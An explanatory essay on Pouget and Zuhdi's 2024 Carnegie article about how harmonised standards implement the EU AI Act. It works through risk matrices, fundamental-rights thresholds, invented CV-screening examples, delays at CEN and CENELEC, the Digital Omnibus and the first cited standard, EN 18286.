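# Pouget and Zuhdi on product safety standards under the EU AI Act

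## How product safety standards work, and what the AI Act asked of them by early 2024

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It works much like older EU laws on lifts or medical devices. A company must make sure an AI system meets a set of safety requirements before selling it in the EU. Those requirements are short and broad, and lawmakers left the technical detail to standards, which are documents that engineers and other experts write in separate organisations.

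*AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* is about that division of labour. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it on 5 March 2024, after EU negotiators had agreed on the Act but before it came into force. It was written by Hadrien Pouget, then an AI policy researcher at Carnegie, and Ranj Zuhdi, a consultant on software quality and regulation who specialises in medical device software. They argued that AI standards were far less complete and mature than those of comparable industries, which threatened to make compliance expensive and enforcement inconsistent. They also thought the gap would be hard to close, partly because of the technology and partly because the Act covers harms such as discrimination, which product standards had seldom dealt with.

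### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

The broad legal duties are called essential requirements. In the AI Act, they apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems used in products or fields that the Act lists, such as medical devices or hiring. They cover areas including risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, which is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, has to meet them.

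Some of the Act's main requirements depend on vague terms. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The person in charge must, for instance, be able to override the system's output or halt the system with a stop button, but the article gives no measure of "effectively". A company that sells software for screening job applications cannot tell from the text whether a recruiter who spends five seconds on each rejection is providing effective oversight. Similarly, *Article 10* in the same text requires data sets to have "the appropriate statistical properties" but leaves the provider to work out which properties those are.

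Standards are meant to supply the answers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, sends a formal request, with a deadline, to the European standardisation organisations. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, which are independent of the EU institutions. They may refuse, but they usually accept even when they doubt they can meet the deadline, according to Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022) in *Standard Setting*, an overview that Pouget began and the other two later updated.

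Experts from the national standards bodies then write the drafts in a technical committee. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and confidentiality rules stop them from discussing drafts in public. Once a working group agrees on a full draft, the national bodies comment on it, the experts revise it, and the national bodies vote. Pouget and colleagues write that, because the process seeks consensus, a working group can save a draft by dropping its most controversial parts, and the finished standard may then cover less than the Commission requested.

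After a successful vote, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, but publication alone gives it no special legal force. The Commission first assesses it against the request and the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of record. Pouget and Zuhdi write as though adoption by CEN and CENELEC were enough, but a published standard can go months without being cited.

A provider that follows a cited harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about AI standards that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority that thinks the system falls short has to show it. Under Article 40, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, a provider that follows a standard on data quality gains no presumption on human oversight unless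 that standard, or another cited one it follows, also covers oversight.

The standards are voluntary. A provider may instead interpret the law itself and defend that interpretation if a regulator challenges it. This option is most useful to companies with large legal departments. Pouget and Zuhdi point to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, whose unclear duties and compliance costs, in their view, fell disproportionately on small and medium-sized firms.

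The Act also has a fallback. Under *Article 41*, in the European Commission's online text, the Commission may write technical rules of its own, known as common specifications. Two conditions apply together. The first is that the Commission has requested a harmonised standard and one of four things has gone wrong:

- the standardisation organisations refused the request;
- they missed the deadline;
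- the standards do too little about fundamental rights;
- the standards do not match the request.

The second condition is that the Commission has not cited a harmonised standard for the requirements in the Official Journal and is unlikely to do so within a reasonable period. Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard on the same requirements. But they are more binding than standards, because a provider that departs from them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

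### Rating and reducing a risk

Pouget and Zuhdi looked to industries that have had safety standards for decades, chiefly machinery and medical devices, to judge what good AI standards would look like. Safety work in these industries begins with a risk management system, a documented process for identifying, rating, reducing and monitoring a product's risks. The manufacturer lists the hazards of using or misusing the product and gives each hazardous situation two ratings.

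Manufacturers rate each possible harm by severity and likelihood. In the article's example severity scale, "significant" harm means serious injury, permanent impairment or death. "Moderate" harm is a minor injury or impairment that needs medical treatment, and "negligible" harm is no injury or passing discomfort. For likelihood, "very likely" events happen often or always, "possible" events happen a few times in the life of the system, and "unlikely" events happen rarely. Some manufacturers use numerical probabilities instead. A grid called the risk matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level, and the manufacturer's acceptability policy determines what happens at each level.

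An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, shows how this works. The matrix and ratings in this example are invented.

| Severity | Unlikely | Possible | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Medium | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | High |
| Negligible | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose the policy is to accept low risks, to reduce medium risks as far as possible and accept them only if the pump's benefits outweigh them, and never to sell a pump with a high risk. The keypad's beeping wakes patients almost every night. This harm is very likely but negligible, so the risk is low and the manufacturer accepts it. A flat battery may delay an antibiotic long enough for the patient to need extra treatment. This harm is possible and moderate, so the risk is medium. The worst case is a software fault that makes the pump deliver an opioid painkiller far too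 fast. This could kill the patient, and engineers expect it a few times in the life of the pump. The risk is high in the matrix, so the pump cannot go on sale as it is.

The manufacturer now has to reduce the risk, which established sectors do in three steps, in a fixed order. The first is safe design. Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of a surgical instrument with rounded edges; for the pump, it might be a motor too slow to reach the most dangerous rates. The second step is to add protective measures, such as a separate flow sensor that stops the pump and sounds an alarm. The last is to give users information. A warning label can tell nurses to check the rate against the prescription, but a tired nurse may not read it.

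With the new motor and sensor, the engineers rate the overdose as unlikely. It would be just as deadly if it happened, so its severity rating stays the same and the risk level falls only to medium. The manufacturer must show that its safeguards against this residual risk match the state of the art and that the pump's benefits outweigh the risk. In this field, "state of the art" means established good practice rather than the newest research. If the manufacturer can show both, it accepts the risk, records its reasoning and sells the pump. It must then monitor how the pump performs in hospitals and reassess the risk if reports show more overdoses than expected.

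The matrix does little more than record judgments, so it can't settle a disagreement between two engineers about whether a fault is "possible" or "unlikely". According to Pouget and Zuhdi, medicine narrows such disagreements with clinical literature, long-established practice, measurable outcomes, and criteria from regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency. AI providers had much less of this to draw on.

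### How precise a standard can be

The pump's flow sensor protects the patient only if its own electronics and software work. Engineers use the term "functional safety" for the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. The main international standard for it is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It sorts safety functions into four "safety integrity levels" according to the risk that a failure would pose. The level determines how well the function has to perform, and a table lists the measures that developers should take at each level.

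Other industries have adapted the idea. Carmakers use the automotive safety integrity levels of ISO 26262, and makers of medical software, including software for pumps, use the safety classes of IEC 62304. This approach suits conventional software because engineers can test each component against written requirements, first alone and then in combination. Machine learning systems mostly cannot be divided into components that can be tested this way.

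Standards need criteria that are "objectively verifiable", so that two competent people checking the same product agree on whether the company has carried out the required measures. An instruction to "test the alarm adequately" would leave the manufacturer and the auditor to argue about what "adequately" means. Pouget and Zuhdi attribute the phrase "objectively verifiable" to CEN and CENELEC, but the European Commission had also used it in its *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022).

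Pouget and Zuhdi illustrate what the Commission had in mind with a set of rules for medical tests that detect infections such as HIV and SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind COVID-19. The rules fix how many experiments the manufacturer must run, whether laypeople or experts should carry out the test, which metrics to record, and which thresholds a test must exceed to pass. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) contains these rules as part of its common specifications for the highest-risk class of laboratory tests. The requirements vary by type of test even within that class. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reported that 12 of the regulation's 13 annexes deal with specific types of test.

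This case is also a precedent for the fallback in the AI Act. The Commission wrote the rules itself because harmonised standards for some of the requirements were missing, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The industry association MedTech Europe objected that some of the samples the rules call for are very hard to obtain, but the Commission kept the disputed parts. Manufacturers can still use a different solution if it is "at least equivalent" in safety and performance, according to the Commission's page on these specifications.

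It is a demanding yardstick for AI, because an HIV test gives one result for one sample, and a laboratory can independently check whether that result was right.

### The request of May 2023 and the committee at work

Standards for the AI Act were being drafted when the article came out. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission formally requested the standards on 22 May 2023, and both organisations accepted the request.

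The European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the German version of that request, gives 30 April 2025 as the deadline, three months later than in the December 2022 draft. CEN and CENELEC had four months to submit a work programme and then had to report every six months. A draft of their first report was due ten months after they received the request, at about the time Pouget and Zuhdi published.

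The European Commission's *Anhänge des Durchführungsbeschlusses der Kommission über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the annexes to the request, list ten subjects to cover. Eight match the requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. The other two are the quality management system that a provider must run within its organisation and the procedures for checking that systems conform. For every subject, the Commission wanted test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria, though only "to the necessary extent", in the words of the English draft.

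In the annexes, the Commission made a larger concession, accepting that the standards could not always allow for each specific use. They were to be mainly horizontal, applying to high-risk systems of every kind. Where they could not allow for a specific use, they should at least describe a range of technical solutions for the provider to assess and choose from. This is much less specific than a table of pass marks for HIV tests. The Commission asked for measures specific to certain kinds of system only for human oversight and accuracy, and then only "where justified".

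The annexes to the Commission's standardisation request define accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was built for, and warn against confusing this with statistical accuracy. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties welcomed this change in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request* (2023). Shrishak pointed out that a cancer detection system can have high statistical accuracy and still miss a fatal number of cases. Shrishak was less sure about the prominent role the request gives the public interest, because it was unclear how the Commission would check this when some participants in standard-setting had business models that might conflict with it.

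The Act was still under negotiation when the Commission made its request in May 2023, so the Commission worked from its own 2021 proposal. It asked for "European standards or European standardisation deliverables" and left harmonised standards in support of the final Act to a possible later request. On a strict reading, Article 41 allows common specifications only after a request for a harmonised standard, so a missed deadline under the 2023 request would not have been enough.

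Pouget and Zuhdi estimated that a standard usually takes about three years to develop, and the request allowed 23 months, although the committee had a head start. It was still publicly expected to finish on time. In *European AI standardization and the AI Act*, slides dated 2 May 2024, Hilding and Fischer (2024) of Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, gave early 2025 as the date for the standards. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline at the end of April 2025. Meeting it would have left about fifteen months for the Commission to assess and cite the standards, and for companies to put them into practice, before the first high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026.

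## The March 2024 argument about high-risk AI systems

A provider of a high-risk system has to work out how serious each risk is and then reduce it. Pouget and Zuhdi thought that AI, unlike established industries, had no good standards for either task.

### Rights in a matrix made for injuries

Product safety law has traditionally dealt with health and physical safety. Where it addresses fairness, the aim is usually to prevent physical harm. For example, medical device standards encourage manufacturers to include diverse groups in clinical studies because a device that works less well for some patients can physically harm them. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, these provisions lack specific requirements, and doctors still struggle to tell how safe a device is for a particular group.

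The AI Act extends product safety rules to cover fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty. A provider has to decide which rights its system might affect, how serious an infringement would be and which benefits could justify the risk. Courts normally settle such questions, and the answers tend to vary between EU countries.

Three risk management standards require an organisation to document the consequences of a risk and set criteria for accepting it: ISO 31000, the general international standard; ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI; and the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Pouget and Zuhdi found no meaningful guidance in them on how to do so.

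ISO/IEC 23894 also differs from the Act in that it focuses on risks to organisations, as Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *AI Watch*, a review for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. A company might list a lawsuit from a rejected job applicant as a risk to itself, whereas the Act deals with what the applicant loses. JTC 21 later declined to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to a European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) newsletter (2024).

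Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. (The case and its ratings are invented.) The software marks down gaps in employment, so it ranks many women who took parental leave below equally qualified men. The company rates this harm on the severity scale used for the infusion pump. The harm counts as negligible because a rejected applicant has no injury and needs no medical treatment, and as very likely because it happens in every hiring round. In the pump's matrix, that combination is a low risk, so the company may accept it, just as the pump maker accepted a keypad that wakes patients at night.

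Pouget and Zuhdi gave that scale as an example for health and safety only, so the company needs a different scale for discrimination. If it rates a lost interview as moderate, the risk rises from low to high and the company can't sell the software. None of the three frameworks helps the company choose that rating.

The other steps are not much easier for CV software. A nurse can see an overdose and report it, but discrimination by software can be seen only across many applicants. Weighing benefits against risks is also harder. The patient who risks an overdose also gets the painkiller, whereas with CV software the employer saves time and the applicants bear the risk.

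The experts at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret legislation. Two campaigning organisations agreed: ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. They argued that decisions with severe effects on people's rights "need to remain within the remit of the democratic process", with support from experts on equality and on the social effects of technology.

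Pouget and Zuhdi concluded that guidance from the Commission might carry the most legitimacy. Such guidance would only partly address the campaigners' point, since the Commission is not the EU's legislature. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst see a problem of democratic legitimacy whether standards bodies or the Commission fill in the Act's substance.

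### What a 20 percent threshold would measure

Because of this gap, the article first recommends that the Commission consider issuing guidelines or common specifications for assessing risks to fundamental rights. The Commission could define levels of severity for infringements of each right, combine them with likelihood, and work with civil society on how much risk to accept. The rules might have to differ by right and by use.

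Pouget and Zuhdi gave the example of job evaluations, where the Commission could decide that a consistent 20 percent disparity in scores between protected groups, such as men and women, requires further investigation. The threshold might be much lower for a system that controls access to medical services.

Two invented CV systems show how much this leaves undecided. Each scores 100 men and 100 women, and the employer interviews everyone with at least 70 points. System A gives 80 points to 30 men and 15 women, and 60 points to everyone else. System B gives 80 points to 20 men and 20 women, but it gives the remaining men 55 points and the remaining women 35.

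| Invented example | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, men | 66 | 60 |
| Average score, women | 63 | 44 |
| Women's average is lower by | 4.5% | 27% |
| Men interviewed | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Women interviewed | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Women's interview rate is lower by | 50% | 0% |

Only System B exceeds the threshold on average scores, and only System A exceeds it on interview rates, because System A gives women half the men's chance of an interview. System B can also disadvantage women, since an employer that lowers the bar to 50 points would interview all 100 men and still only 20 women. The provider doesn't control that bar, so it can't know from its own tests which outcome its customers will get.

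A percentage gap in scores also depends on where the scale begins. The provider of System B could add 100 points to every score and raise the cutoff by the same amount. Every applicant would get the same result, but the averages would now be 160 and 144, and the gap would fall from 27 to 10 percent. The gap in interview rates is ambiguous too, because in System A it is 50 percent in relative terms but 15 percentage points in absolute terms, which is below 20.

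The figure was only an example, and a disparity above it would lead to an investigation rather than a ban. But a workable rule would have to fix the measure, the bar and the method of comparison as well as the number. Those choices determine which applicants the rule protects, so engineers had good reason to leave them to someone with a mandate. Once that person or body decides, two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. The main obstacle to an objectively verifiable standard for this kind of discrimination is therefore the lack of authority to make these choices, rather than difficulty with measurement.

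### Why standards for reducing AI risks stayed vague

The article's second challenge concerns the measures that make a system safer. Electrical standards can set limits for voltage, current or electromagnetic fields, but requirements in AI standards are more subjective. Some standards organisations suggested that the EU should not use its product safety framework for AI if it wanted both "subjective testing" and a high level of legal certainty.

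Older standards cover some AI products but offer little help. A medical device that contains AI must still meet medical device standards, but Pouget and Zuhdi found little in them on how to evaluate the AI. The software part of IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights had noted that the field also had no agreed way of describing datasets, so people often called for "high quality data" without defining it.

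The article relied on the Joint Research Centre's review to evaluate standards written specifically for AI. Pouget and Zuhdi reported that all eight standards in the review had middling or poor "maturity and level of detail", and that almost all would make compliance hard to assess.

Soler Garrido and colleagues had two experts read each document independently and then agree on a joint assessment. They also scored how well each document covered individual requirements in the Commission's proposal for the Act, where 1 meant full coverage with the best level of detail. The highest score was 0.75, for the treatment of record-keeping in a draft standard on transparency. The best scores were 0.56 for risk management, 0.50 for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and 0.38 for the Act's transparency requirement. The draft standard on transparency scored only 0.22 on that last requirement, because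 it deals mainly with explaining a system's behaviour and covers only part of what the Act requires in the instructions for use.

This is weaker evidence about AI standards in general than the article suggests. All eight documents came from one body, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Three were lists of certification criteria rather than standards, and several were unfinished drafts. Soler Garrido and colleagues were more positive in their discussion, where they called the standards mature and three of them highly valuable, and they warned readers not to rely on the scores alone. But their detailed comments support the article's main criticism. For instance, they found that the certification criteria for transparency used terms such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "be mindful of", which leave much to the individual assessor's judgment.

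The draft on transparency became IEEE 7001-2021, which Pouget and Zuhdi chose as an example of a good standard that still falls short. It sets out five measurable levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and auditors. At one level, users must be able to request a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done, and an auditor can check that this function exists. However, the standard does not link the levels to a risk assessment. Under IEC 61508, a greater risk leads to a stricter safety level, but a company with CV software can't tell from IEEE 7001 which level of transparency it needs.

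An auditor would also struggle to judge whether the explanation is accurate. The CV software might give "too little relevant experience" as the reason when the employment gap lowered the score. Soler Garrido and colleagues found the same weakness in a draft ISO/IEC document on explainability. Its drafters acknowledged that, for some methods, researchers do not know whether the explanation reflects how the system reached its decision. The reviewers therefore thought the highest levels in the IEEE draft might be hard to achieve, and noted that the Act did not strictly require them.

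### Checking parts and testing the whole

Pouget and Zuhdi traced much of this vagueness to the way developers build AI. An infusion pump's software might contain a function that turns a prescribed dose into a motor speed. Engineers can check that function against its written requirement by giving it doses for which they know the correct speed, and then test it together with the alarm and the flow sensor.

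A machine learning model that ranks CVs has no separate function for judging experience. Training on examples adjusts a very large number of internal values that jointly produce each score. Nobody wrote a requirement for any single value, so developers cannot check the values one by one and have to test the whole model on sample CVs. The results may be a poor guide to how the model will perform for an employer whose applicants have unfamiliar qualifications. Pouget and Zuhdi compared conventional software to an engine and most machine learning systems to the human body. In their view, the difficulty of checking machine learning systems explains why many AI standards concentrate on governance, transparency and human control and remain vague about technical specifications.

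Pouget and Zuhdi mentioned one attempt to do better. ISO and IEC had announced a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, with requirements for using AI "within a safety-related function". The two organisations use technical specifications as precursors to full standards while much is still uncertain.

An opaque system can still have a precise standard, though. How precise a standard can be depends at least as much on whether someone can check the system's results as on whether engineers can understand how it works. The EU's rules for HIV tests are precise even though they judge each test by its results, because laboratories know which samples are infected. But an employer that screens CVs with software never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so it can't count how many good ones the software turned away.

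Driverless cars are a useful test of this, because crashes can be counted. The article used them as an example of the limits of testing, noting that Waymo and Cruise, two American robotaxi companies, had logged over a million miles of evaluations, yet unacceptable accidents still occurred. A million miles is a small sample for measuring crash rates. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), human drivers in a recent comparison had 4.06 crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars had 1.28. At those rates, the expected difference over one million miles is about three crashes, which could easily be due to chance.

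That comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and covers about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes per mile in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo's own figures from September 2026 also show fewer injury-causing crashes, 82 percent below its human benchmark, and put its driverless total at about 270 million miles (Waymo, 2026).

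The IIHS result is less reliable for any one city. It is based on 64 crashes in driverless operation, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The data end in December 2024, and IIHS thinks the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

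Driverless cars, the article's example of an AI product that testing had failed to make safe, no longer support its argument well. Accidents still happen, but product safety law has never demanded zero risk. The article's narrower point, that tests do not reliably predict behaviour in new situations, holds up better. The strongest evidence about the cars' safety came from counting crashes on public roads after they were in service, and because of the differences between cities, a result from Phoenix may not hold elsewhere. Regulators of CV software would find it harder to learn this way, because discrimination leaves no equivalent of a crash report.

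### Narrower standards, better inspectors and the objection from rights

Pouget and Zuhdi made three recommendations for the second challenge. They first recommended that the European standardisation organisations state exactly which technologies, learning methods and uses each AI standard covers, and publish a map of which standards apply where. An accuracy test for a translation system may be useless for a car's image recognition.

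Pouget and Zuhdi also wanted sector standards that adapt the general ones. They proposed that standards writers first identify which of the Act's requirements existing sector standards already meet, then select the general measures that suit the sector. Explanations matter a great deal in hiring, for example, but a doctor in an emergency may have no time to read one and needs other safeguards. Sector standards fit the evidence on testing, since a standard for one use can specify the outcome to check. But this approach requires many more standards, and the Commission had asked mainly for general, or "horizontal", ones.

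Finally, the EU should invest in AI experts for market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products already on sale, and for notified bodies, which are authorised to assess products before sale. If standards can't be precise, assessment depends more on people who know which questions to ask. But as Kaminski and Selbst explain, third parties assess systems with safety implications, while providers of systems that affect fundamental rights generally certify their own. Better experts at notified bodies would therefore do little about CV software, where guidance on risk is weakest.

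The legal scholars Almada and Petit (2025) object to the framework itself. In *The EU AI Act*, they describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety law and fundamental rights protection, and argue that it can fail if it does not account for the structural differences between the two. In an early abstract, they warned that the mixture might deliver too little of both.

Kaminski and Selbst explain that product safety law tolerates some harm, which is why it has recalls, whereas cases under EU fundamental rights law typically depend on whether someone has violated a right. Violations are also hard to quantify, so they fit poorly into a system that rates risks. Many of the authorities that will enforce the Act know more about products than about rights. Finland, for instance, gave a central role to its transport and communications agency.

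The Act also gives individuals few direct rights. Under the GDPR, a person can complain to a data protection authority and sue either the authority or the company. The national court can refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Act includes a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but no general right to sue a provider.

On this view, the article's first recommendation would make matters worse, because a scale of severity for discrimination seems to imply that some discrimination by companies is permissible.

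Kaminski and Selbst themselves give the best reply: the Act was never meant to be the only protection for rights. The Charter and the GDPR still apply, and they give individuals the rights and remedies that the Act leaves out. Product rules can also help where lawsuits work badly. A rejected applicant rarely knows how the software scored anyone else, but a provider can compare scores for men and women before selling it.

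The reply depends on the other laws working well, and those laws are incomplete. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, so rules on compensation for harm from AI will continue to differ between EU countries. But the reply does answer the objection that a threshold permits discrimination. If a provider must investigate a 20 percent gap, a 19 percent gap is not automatically lawful. Meeting a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only, so an applicant who can show discrimination could still rely on the laws that prohibit it.

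## Writing the standards for high-risk systems, from 2024 to December 2026

Pouget and Zuhdi expected AI standards to take years and to stay vague where rights are at stake. Their view on timing is easy to check, but their view on content is harder to check because by early December 2026 the Commission had cited only one AI Act standard in the Official Journal, and it covers how a provider runs its organisation.

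### From a missed deadline to a faster procedure

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline and then a later target of August 2025. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert who chairs the AIQI Consortium, reported that the two organisations now expected to adopt the standards in 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gave the same year for the first standards.

In a blog post about the delay, Smith described the scale of the work and heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation rules and governance. Smith thought these debates reflected a tension between finishing by August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to apply, and producing sound standards with broad support. The Commission had also requested the standards before the Act was final and later had to amend the request, which probably made the work harder.

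These causes overlap only partly with the difficulties that Pouget and Zuhdi described, because the two wrote little about how hundreds of experts would organise the work. Their estimate of about three years was still close, as CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard three years and seven weeks after the Commission's request.

Companies meanwhile had to prepare for standards that existed only as drafts. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) asked 23 organisations that develop AI applications, including the language model company Mistral and the defence company Helsing, how they were dealing with this. The researchers paid particular attention to start-ups and small firms, and called harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act. A delay is hardest on firms with few lawyers, so interviews with leading companies such as Mistral may understate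 the problem.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes to the usual procedure. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". The drafts would still go to the Enquiry, a public consultation in which the national standards bodies vote and comment. But if the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote that usually follows and leave the comments for the next version of the standard.

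An obvious objection to the faster procedure is that it weakens consensus. In a hypothetical case, a national body approves a draft standard on bias during the Enquiry but comments that its tests overlook older job applicants. The usual procedure would let the experts add a test for this before the formal vote, but under the faster one CEN and CENELEC would publish the draft without it. If the Commission then cited the standard, companies could rely on the incomplete version until a new one replaced it.

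CEN and CENELEC answered that the Enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that JTC 21 would start on the next version immediately after publication. They had also consulted the organisations that represent groups such as consumers and workers in standardisation. The faster procedure may have an advantage, because a small group can keep controversial detail that a large one would drop. But that detail would have less agreement behind it, which matters most for questions about rights.

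The boards wanted the standards to be available by the fourth quarter of 2026, so even under the accelerated plan they would have arrived after the duties began.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the law to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) told readers not to expect much effect from the proposal on the work of JTC 21.

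The outcome was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. In the recitals, which give the reasons for the law, lawmakers blame late standards and the late establishment of national authorities for "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". They rejected the moving start date and set fixed dates.

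| High-risk AI systems | Original start of duties | New start of duties |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates give companies more certainty about when their duties start. Under the Commission's proposal, companies that help write the standards could have postponed their own duties by working slowly, and fixed dates remove that incentive. But the duties will now start even if the standards are late again, and the recitals say only that the Commission "should ensure" that support is in place in time.

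For companies with stand-alone systems, the extra time from the Omnibus did little more than make up for the earlier delay in the standards. Under the original plan, CEN and CENELEC would have finished the standards about fifteen months before the duties began. If they finish the remaining standards at the end of 2026, only eleven months will be left before the duties begin. The Commission took three months to cite the first standard. At that pace, companies would have about eight months to apply the others, though the Commission may need longer for standards on harder subjects.

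People who worry about weaker protection object that the Omnibus's postponement lets more systems avoid the requirements. The Omnibus leaves most of the requirements in place, and its recitals state that protection will not be reduced. But the original Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, and the postponement extends this exemption to sixteen more months of new systems. A company that first sells its CV software in November 2027 may go on selling the same version to new customers for years. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

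How much the exemption matters will depend on which changes count as significant. A lift may keep the same design for decades, but companies update software often. If retraining a model that ranks CVs counts as significant, most exempt systems will soon have to comply; otherwise, the exemption could last as long as the product.

The Omnibus also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery, one of the two sectors that Pouget and Zuhdi had used for comparison. An industrial robot with an AI camera that stops the arm when a worker comes close would have had to meet both the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. EU lawmakers removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

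The AI Act standards still matter to the robot's maker. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own cited standards or common specifications on AI, a machine that follows the AI Act's standards or specifications is presumed to meet the new requirements on AI. Other sectors may also get partial relief. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as particular AI Act duties, so that it can limit those duties.

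### The first standard, EN 18286

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the policies, procedures and records a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its AI systems.

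That is a large claim for a standard on quality management. The standard mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and it applies to every sector. It covers governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. Some of the terms in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft, are general management-system terms.

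For the company with the CV software, this means showing that it has a procedure for finding and correcting discrimination, that someone is responsible for it and that staff follow it. Two auditors could agree on whether the company has shown this but still disagree about whether a 20 percent gap in interview rates between men and women is acceptable, because a company can follow the procedure properly and reach either conclusion.

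EN 18286 is consistent with Pouget and Zuhdi's observation that AI standards concentrate on governance and stay vague about technical specifications, but it is weak evidence for it. Article 17 requires organisational processes, so any standard written for it would focus on process. A quality management standard for infusion pumps wouldn't specify a safe flow rate either. EN 18286 was probably also one of the easier standards to finish, because companies in other sectors have used quality management systems for decades.

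ANEC, the consumer organisation that had opposed letting standards bodies make decisions about rights, welcomed EN 18286. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), it praised the standard for turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, and expected stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. The two positions are consistent because a standard about process does not set how much discrimination risk is acceptable.

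There is also some doubt about how much legal protection the standard gives. The European Commission's amended standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI systems themselves. That range leaves out Article 17. The Omnibus uses broader wording for future standards on AI in products, referring to a presumption for "requirements or obligations" in a part of the Act that includes Article 17. On either reading, a provider that follows only EN 18286 still has to find its own way of showing that its system is accurate enough or that a person can oversee it effectively.

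### The standards still to come

The standards on risk management, bias, accuracy and robustness will be a better test of the article. By early December 2026 the Commission had cited none of them, and CEN and CENELEC's end-of-year target was only weeks away. The two bodies had presented EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks in a series that would also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

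There is no shortage of AI standards in general. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counted 44 published standards and 48 in development at the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC in July 2026. But an international standard creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act unless CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission cites it. JTC 21 is writing its own standard on risk management.

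That standard has to deal with fundamental rights. It could set levels of severity for different infringements or require each provider to define and justify its own. The second is more likely, given how reluctant the experts were to interpret the law. That would improve documentation, but the CV company would still have to decide for itself how severe a lost interview is.

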